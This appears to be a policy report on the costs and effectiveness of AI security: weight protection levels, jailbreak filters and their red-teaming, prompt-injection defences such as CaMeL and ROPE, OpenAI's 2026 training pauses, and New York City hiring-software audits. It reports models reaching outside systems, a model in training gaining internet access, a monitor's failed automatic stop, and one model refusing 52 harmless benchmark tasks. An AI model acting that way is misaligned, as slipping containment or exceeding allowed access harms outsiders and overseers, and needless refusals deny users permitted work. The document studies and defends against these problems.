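These measures resemble those in the SL5 draft but are meant to stop a much weaker attacker. Anthropic's technical report on the new standard describes the goal as protecting weights against non-state attackers, which is closest to SL3, two levels below the SL5 draft. Anthropic also sells access to its models over the internet, and RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

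Other companies had promised less. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, reviewed policies from early 2025. He found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass deaths. He found no commitment to specific security measures in OpenAI's policy, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies often revise such policies, and they may do more than their policies say.

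AI developers can fall short of even SL2, which requires companies to keep weights on servers. In the undated talk *Security*, Thiergart said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

Some of the missing pieces are under development. Irregular, the security company whose staff helped write the expert ranking of AI security priorities, has published a design for confidential computing with Anthropic. Irregular's chief executive also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, which recommends the technology, so the two endorsements are not independent. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft released in July, reviews threats and security gaps in AI data centres. NIST also held a workshop that month, with sessions on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3, the level that more companies could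 plausibly reach soon (NIST, 2026).

### Research ideas are harder to contain

A rival that cannot steal a model might steal the methods for building one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It draws on a workshop with 20 experts and identifies 44 attack routes. Six are new, including questioning employees in casual conversation, watching someone's screen and learning from former staff.

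Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are hard to protect because they fit into a few sentences. Even if a company limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, a 2,000-byte description would take two thousandths of a second to send, and an employee could also remember it. A company can confine its weights to a few servers, but ideas also exist in code, documents, chat messages and slides.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second of their five levels, staff share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The third level adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and the fourth separates compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different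 areas.

The higher levels also intrude much further into employees' daily lives. At the fourth level, staff would face strict limits on foreign travel. They would also have to report certain relationships, submit publications for review and take holidays so that colleagues could notice irregularities in their absence. The fifth level bans remote work on protected insights and includes living quarters on site. Experts from intelligence mostly considered the advanced physical protections essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

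Guarding weights is less valuable when insights are poorly protected, but how much less depends on the thief. A thief can use stolen weights almost immediately, but using a stolen training method also requires chips, data and skilled engineers. A small group therefore gains far more from weights, while a well-funded state might use insights to improve several generations of its own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights.

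Rivals can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the original's answers. This requires only access to the model's outputs. Just Security, a law and policy journal, discusses distillation campaigns, disclosed in February 2026, by Chinese laboratories against US frontier models. An isolated SL5 network would keep outsiders from querying the model, but that protection ends once the company sells access to it.

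### What delay is worth

Even a company that prevents all these kinds of theft cannot stop others from developing similar models themselves. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how this affects attempts to keep dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors. In his model, actors have a reason to acquire a capability when

value of the capability to them > cost of acquiring it

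The cost of developing a given AI capability falls as hardware improves, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors can therefore develop it over time, even if governments never relax their rules, and monitoring them all becomes harder. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of a capability for a limited time but may not contain it permanently.

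Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce today and its cost falls at the same rate. A group willing to pay $12.5 million would have to wait for three halvings, or two years. Stealing the weights would let it skip the wait, so perfect weight security would delay this group by at most two years, and by less if costs fell faster.

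Whether a two-year delay justifies the expense depends on how defenders use it, because without preparation, weight security would mostly postpone the harm. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, for example, defenders could spend the time repairing them. Sytsma recommends using the delay to build defences around the other inputs an attacker needs to cause harm, since these may remain scarce after the models have become common. For a dangerous biological capability, that could mean controlling access to laboratory materials.

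The cost of SL5 is uncertain, but Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would require tens of billions of dollars. Like Gekker and colleagues, he expects companies to spend too little on protection that largely benefits others. He adds that they fear falling behind competitors that spend less. He therefore wants the US government to own the facilities and run them in partnership with companies. Taxpayers would then pay for much of the protection, an expense that is easier to justify if it serves national security than if it mainly protects a company's trade secrets.

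Defenders of early spending also point out that chip designers need years to add security features, and that a company cannot add them to chips it has already bought. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, argues that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. Companies are building data centres at record speed, so each year of delay increases the number that owners would have to rebuild or replace.

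Spending early is also risky because a company could build expensive facilities around requirements that later change. The SL5 draft still has no bandwidth figure and has not settled the question of links between sites. Nevo's plan reduces this risk by starting with a feasibility study and small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them. A company could use these facilities to test the technology and train staff before committing to a full-scale site, and to protect a model that proves unexpectedly dangerous after training.

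## Filters and restricted permissions in deployed systems

A company that sells access to its model has to let outside text reach it, even if the weights stay secret. Some users try to get dangerous help from the model, and outsiders plant prompt injections in the emails and web pages it reads. Developers can filter the text going in and out, or limit what an AI agent may do after reading it. Researchers have tested both approaches by running the same tasks with and without the safeguard, so the evidence on benefits and drawbacks is much better than for development guidelines or weight security.

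### How Anthropic trains its filters

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its refusals. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because a novice trying to build a weapon would need many correct answers in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters designed to stop universal jailbreaks. Each filter is a language model that Anthropic has retrained solely to estimate whether a text is harmful.

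Training the filter starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the guarded model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes large numbers of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds simulated jailbreak attempts, and the researchers mix in ordinary harmless text. They can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

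In the 2025 design, one filter checks the request before the model answers. Another scores the answer as the model writes it and stops the model if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers, such as help with chemistry homework.

### Results of the first generation

The 2025 results come from more than one system. One was an early prototype, which human red-teamers attacked for more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate, with bounties of up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten weapons-related questions. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a usable product.

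Sharma and colleagues then built a version that needed less computation and covered only chemical weapons. In tests on computer-generated jailbreak attempts, including techniques kept out of the training data, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Computation rose by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. A similar version that also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons had a false-refusal rate of about 1.74%.

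The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on a different system from the one that showed the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals. Anthropic says that participants in a bug bounty programme later found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

### Cheaper filters in 2026

The first filters judged requests and answers separately, so they could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request. Red-teamers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the filter needed 50% more computation.

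To reduce computation, the team added a lightweight first screen. The screen can flag conversations more readily because it sends them to a better classifier instead of refusing them. In the final version, the screen is a "linear probe", a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

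| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap screen, then classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the fall in computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run a model, down from 23.7%.

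The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, which compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

The gain in security is probably real but uncertain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the third system in the table, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic employees wrote the paper, but British and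 American government testers also attacked various versions.

### Why a small error rate blocks many people

A popular AI service receives so many harmless requests that even a very accurate filter makes many mistakes:

false refusals = harmless requests × error rate

A filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests would block 100,000 out of 100 million. It would block 380,000 at an error rate of 0.38% and 50,000 at 0.05%.

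Most requests the filter blocks will also be harmless, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the same service receives 1,000 requests for help with weapons, and the filter catches 95% of them. If it wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, it blocks 950 dangerous requests and 100,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its refusals are wrong.

This trade-off may still be worthwhile if each correct refusal could prevent a poisoning, but it clearly would not be for a filter that blocks rude poems. The average also obscures differences between users, since a toxicologist might run into the filter every week while a novelist might never encounter it.

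### CaMeL separates instructions from data

Filters can only stop malicious text that they recognise. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), treats all outside text as possibly hostile and restricts what it can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the method. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague, Julie.

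1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program: find the notes, summarise them, send the summary to Julie. It never sees the notes.
2. A second model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to email or any other tool.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the data against security rules, such as a rule that private files may go only to people authorised to read them.

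If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to a stranger, nothing happens, however the instruction is worded, because the program has no such step. CaMeL's design therefore rules out any attack that depends on adding an action to the plan.

This design does not guarantee an accurate summary, since hidden text can still mislead the second model. Hidden text may also affect which action the agent takes if the program contains alternatives, such as telling Julie one thing if the meeting went ahead and another if it did not. The security rules can catch some misuse of data, but only if someone has written a suitable rule.

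The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, because one agent's output may become another's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and outside data to each other through separate channels.

### The tasks CaMeL leaves unfinished

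*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while reading material that may contain prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on it as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Later measurements are much less favourable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the 57 banking, travel and messaging tasks. The attack columns show results for the benchmark's standard injections.

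| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

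On average, CaMeL cut the share of tasks completed from 73% to 37%. It protected GPT-4o-mini against attacks that otherwise worked more than half the time. It had no measured benefit for Claude Haiku 4.5, which already resisted nearly all of these attacks, but still lowered that model's completion rate by 30 percentage points.

Much of the loss occurs because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the required actions depend on the list, which the planner hasn't read. An ordinary agent would read the list before choosing its actions, but an attacker can exploit that freedom.

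CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4.1's completion rate from 78% to 38%, but GPT-5.5's only from 87% to 73%. Claude Fable 5's rate fell from 91% to 84% on the 45 tasks it attempted. It refused the other 52 even when they contained no attack, perhaps because the benchmark resembled a hacking exercise.

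### Checking where each detail came from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer the best trade-off published that year for open-ended tasks. Its system lets the agent read everything and change its plan as it goes, and checks only the sensitive details of actions that have effects outside the conversation, such as who receives a payment or an email.

Before the agent starts, a separate model reads the user's request and decides where each sensitive detail may come from. Permitted sources might include the request, the user's own protected records, or an email from a verified sender whom the user named. Ordinary code then enforces those decisions, so an attacker cannot get around them with persuasive text. If the user asks the agent to reply to Alice, it can use the address on Alice's verified email but not one listed for her on a stranger's web page.

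Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks that often require the agent to find out what to do along the way. Across four models, attacks succeeded 0.2% to 0.3% of the time with ROPE, compared with 37% to 62% without a defence. Agents using ROPE completed 59% to 84% as many tasks as unprotected ones.

CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks. It failed even when the request spelled out every detail, so the inability to plan ahead cannot fully explain the result. The set-up may have contributed, since Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of what each tool returns before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Three of ROPE's authors also helped create AgentDyn, which is another reason for an independent comparison.

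The choice between ROPE and CaMeL is less clear on the more predictable AgentDojo tasks. *AutoDojo* found that, with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 60% of tasks and CaMeL completed 26%, but ROPE let through 6.4% of the standard attacks while CaMeL stopped them all.

ROPE also blocks some tasks that users want done. In one test, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill by following the instructions in the bill. ROPE refused because the account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have written. Of the 96 harmless runs that failed after ROPE blocked something, 83 failed for similar reasons. A check on origin cannot distinguish a real account number from a fraudulent one if either would come from the bill. The user can type in the number, but that is part of the work the agent was supposed to do.

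How a developer implements these ideas matters as much as the ideas themselves. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to agents that type commands into a computer, and found no measurable reduction in attacks. The result applies only to that adaptation, but a customer told that a product uses "CaMeL-style" protection should still ask for test results on that product.

### Fixed tests flatter defences

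Many studies test a defence on a fixed set of attack texts. A filter can score well by recognising features those texts happen to share, but a real attacker who fails will try something else. An adaptive test imitates this by changing the attack in response to the defence.

Ma and colleagues built *AutoDojo* to compare how defences perform against fixed and adaptive attacks. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. CaMeL stopped all attacks of both kinds, as expected of a defence that does not depend on recognising them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers could get past all 12 of the published defences it examined, although the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of them.

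Fixed tests can also make unprotected models look safer than they are. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark without CaMeL. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a harder test, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, although the organisers made the attackers' task easier by letting them see the whole conversation. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that it can do without protection. In the benchmark, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed by about 13 percentage points, but the benchmark cannot measure how much security CaMeL adds because the model resisted every attack without it.

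The human red-teaming of Anthropic's filters deserves more weight than the fall in attack success from 86% to 4.4% on a prepared set of attacks, because the red-teamers could adapt their attacks to the filters.

### Who pays for the protection

The developer pays for the computation, engineering and testing. Anthropic's first red-teaming programme paid out $95,000, a small sum compared with the cost of adding 23.7% to the computation behind a popular chatbot. Now that the filters add only about 1%, the burden on the developer has fallen much more than the burden on users.

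Filters and restricted permissions leave users with refusals and unfinished tasks, while the people who benefit most from a filter against weapons may not use the product at all. A developer may underestimate the burden on users because it sees its computing bill regularly but may never hear from a chemist who gives up after a refusal. Some of the people refused are also defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in.

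A developer can also save money in ways that leave its users with more work. Ma and colleagues used a powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, to decide which sources ROPE should trust. When they used cheaper models instead, the share of tasks that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed fell from 37% to between 20% and 23%, and successful attacks rose from 0.3% to between 1.6% and 5.8%. If the makers of the hypothetical dental email assistant used a cheaper model for this step, they would save a little on each message, but the receptionists would have to finish more of the work by hand.

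## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

Filters and restricted permissions protect the public once a model is on sale, but a model can do damage while its developer is training and testing it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's. By October, OpenAI had twice paused some of its most valuable research to improve its security. It has published part of the cost.

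### The first pause, announced on August 18

OpenAI halted some research right after the July incident, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. A second worry arose on August 7, when the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the July incident, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework required safeguards at that level during development, even for a model the company never planned to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

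OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The post gave no exact dates but used the past tense, so the pause was probably over by then. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while OpenAI used smaller runs to study how its models behaved. A "significant number" of jobs involving Astra or hacking also had to wait until staff could move them into more secure computing environments, starting with safety research.

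This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety concerns (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Other research and product work continued. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). On September 1, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*).

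### The second pause, September 20 to October 1

By September OpenAI had cut its frontier models off from the live internet during training. Instead, they searched and browsed an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages. But on September 20 a model in training gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI first stopped only that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The second pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, so it wrote off whatever it had spent on that run.

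Training restarted on October 1. OpenAI announced this on October 23, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes in full. The statement makes clear that the offline training environment already existed before the September incident, so the incident was a failure of that safeguard. Some news reports wrongly presented offline training as a response to the incident.

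### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes the rules now in force. Frontier training has no live internet access. OpenAI has introduced written safety cases. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. For a training run, the argument might depend on the claim that the model cannot reach the internet, and the evidence might include tests in which other strong models tried to reach it. In September, OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review each safety case and that any one of them be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for training would be accountable for the safety case in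 their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. New abilities can appear with each generation of models, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

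The run that went wrong on September 20 already had a safety case. It relied on two assumptions: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, but the second seems to have held, since staff received an alert. Writing the assumptions down probably helped OpenAI see which other runs depended on the false one, though it did not prevent the incident.

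### What the 20% figure measures

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The number is easy to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) likened it to setting aside a fifth of an advanced computing cluster for policing models. But the 20% does not apply to all the computing that OpenAI spends on running models internally, as Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, noted. The effect on the whole company depends on how much it monitors:

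increase in total computing = 20% × share of total computing that OpenAI monitors

If the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's computing power, total use would rise by 6%, and if it used 80%, by 16%. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the share. The share has probably grown, because the August rules mainly covered training and evaluations in which capable models used tools, whereas by November OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and public uses.

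A spokesperson said in August that customers would not pay for the monitoring because the cost came from internal research. OpenAI's investors therefore bear the cost, and the company does not expect a profit before 2030. It is unclear whether the same promise covers monitoring of public use.

The cost may fall, as it did for Anthropic's chatbot filters once a cheap first screen did most of the checking. But OpenAI's system already reserves its most expensive checks for suspicious cases, so it may have less room for similar savings.

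### Costs without a published total

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives few numbers.

| Cost | What is known | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating the July incident | Experts who spoke to Forlini estimated $4 million to $15 million in computing | Its own total |
| Halted training | Two weeks, then 11 days; the largest run had no restart date in mid-August | How much computing power stood idle |
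| Moving work to secure environments | Many jobs were waiting in August | The number of jobs, the length of the wait and the staff time |
| Attacking its own defences | It reserved "substantial compute" for this | The amount |
| Slower releases | It held back GPT-6.1 Astra | The delay to each model and the lost revenue |

Even complete figures would be hard to interpret. Chips that stop training one model can do other work, so the cost of a pause is the value of the delayed research minus the value of the work done instead, and OpenAI itself may not know that difference.

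The staff time is probably large. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously, explained that thousands of researchers build, change and test the models' training environments, which need access to many different tools. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) describes his frustration with commenters who kept telling him to just unplug the models.

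InfoCom also reports an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the security gain would justify this burden for a company acting alone. The offline world is a compromise that isolates the models without requiring researchers to live beside the computers. It falls well short of the isolated network in the SL5 draft, which also aims to keep foreign spies out.

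### Evidence that the rules work

The September incident tested the rules OpenAI had announced a month earlier, with mixed results. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff received an alert, but the automatic stop failed, and they shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later. The August rules required staff to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, the response took five times as long as the rules allowed.

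OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control would have saved little time in September unless someone had given the order sooner. OpenAI has also proposed pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, which would address that delay more directly.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the training environment. It reported that the models found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is better evidence than a fixed list of attacks would provide, because the models could adapt. But the finding does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. The models also found other serious weaknesses, which OpenAI used to strengthen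 its defences. A more capable model might succeed where these failed, so OpenAI has to keep repeating the test.

The exercise benefited outsiders by exposing a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into much web software. Corrected versions have since been released. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports this and adds that two outside evaluators who had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems had not verified its fixes. Most of the evidence for the new rules therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

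### Anthropic takes its evaluations offline

Anthropic accepted a similar restriction in October 2026 after finding that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It judged the real-world effects minimal but suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. It also moved some public tests offline and dropped others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*.

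OpenAI's rule covers frontier training, and the company says that most evaluations do not need the internet either. Anthropic's suspension applies to evaluations, where the loss may be greater because a stored copy of a website cannot fully reproduce how the real one responds. A developer that tests agents only offline may therefore learn less about how they will behave for customers.

Neither company has published a measurable condition for restoring access. Anthropic first wants to establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It says its new blocking tools stopped every case it had reported, but those were all known cases. OpenAI will wait for improvements that "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain this phrase.

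### Paying after a scare, and pausing alone

The optimistic reading is that AI companies will accept delays to improve security once an incident makes the danger plain. OpenAI delayed research while competing with other companies and shortly before an expected stock market listing. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the first pause a positive sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she thinks what matters is that companies take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because they have to.

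Anthropic's conduct also supports this reading. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause if it followed its existing safeguards. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In April, before the scare, it had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

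The sceptical reading is that a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was genuine but expected its length and strength to depend partly on market pressure. A company that considers only its own interests will pause when

losses the pause is likely to prevent > cost of the delay + business lost to rivals

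The left side includes harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face only if the company expects that harm to lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. It also includes the loss of staff, and Freedman believes that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The last term depends on what competitors do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which every company might prefer a general slowdown but none can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI has since said much the same about its own pause, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

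OpenAI's framework was meant to make such decisions depend less on the mood at the time, and in August it did require extra safeguards for Astra. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra might have crossed the threshold. The framework also allowed the company's leaders to reject the advice of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it announced the first pause.

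Secrecy makes the trap worse, because a pause that rivals cannot see gives them no reason to slow down too. OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their training that summer, but in mid-August the public impression was that only OpenAI was. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and both companies endorsed it. Adler told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

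The sceptics have the stronger case about a longer pause. OpenAI's two known pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the company was preparing to release Astra between them. Neither shows whether it would hold back for many months while a competitor sold a better model.

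## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires yearly independent audits of software that screens or ranks job applicants. This legal duty leaves companies less choice than OpenAI had when it decided for itself when to pause and restart. The audits look for bias by sex and race and do not examine security. But the law was the first anywhere to require audits of commercial algorithms, so researchers have had more than three years to study how companies respond.

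### What the employer must do

The employer or employment agency that uses the software is responsible for the audit, not the vendor that built it, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped develop the tool. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones.

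The auditor's main task is a short calculation, which DCWP (2023) set out in its final rule:

selection rate = applicants who advance ÷ applicants assessed

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for each racial group and for combinations such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of choosing them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

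US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that hiring software must meet.

The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and the rates and ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it on them. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023), the fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and applicants cannot sue under the law. Fines can accumulate daily, up to a theoretical $547,500 a year. The law's text is unclear on whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

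### Few employers posted anything

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about jobs in shops or warehouses.

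| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might use it in a way the law does not cover. It might have sent its notices by email, which the law allows, or posted the audit on a page the students did not find. It might also have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. An outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many are required to, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

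The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two sent audits, and one said it had stopped using the software for jobs in New York.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law may not cover much of that software.

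### The state checks the city's enforcement

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

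The state's auditors tested how the city handles complaints by calling 311, its public hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer they were accusing, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits the law requires and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

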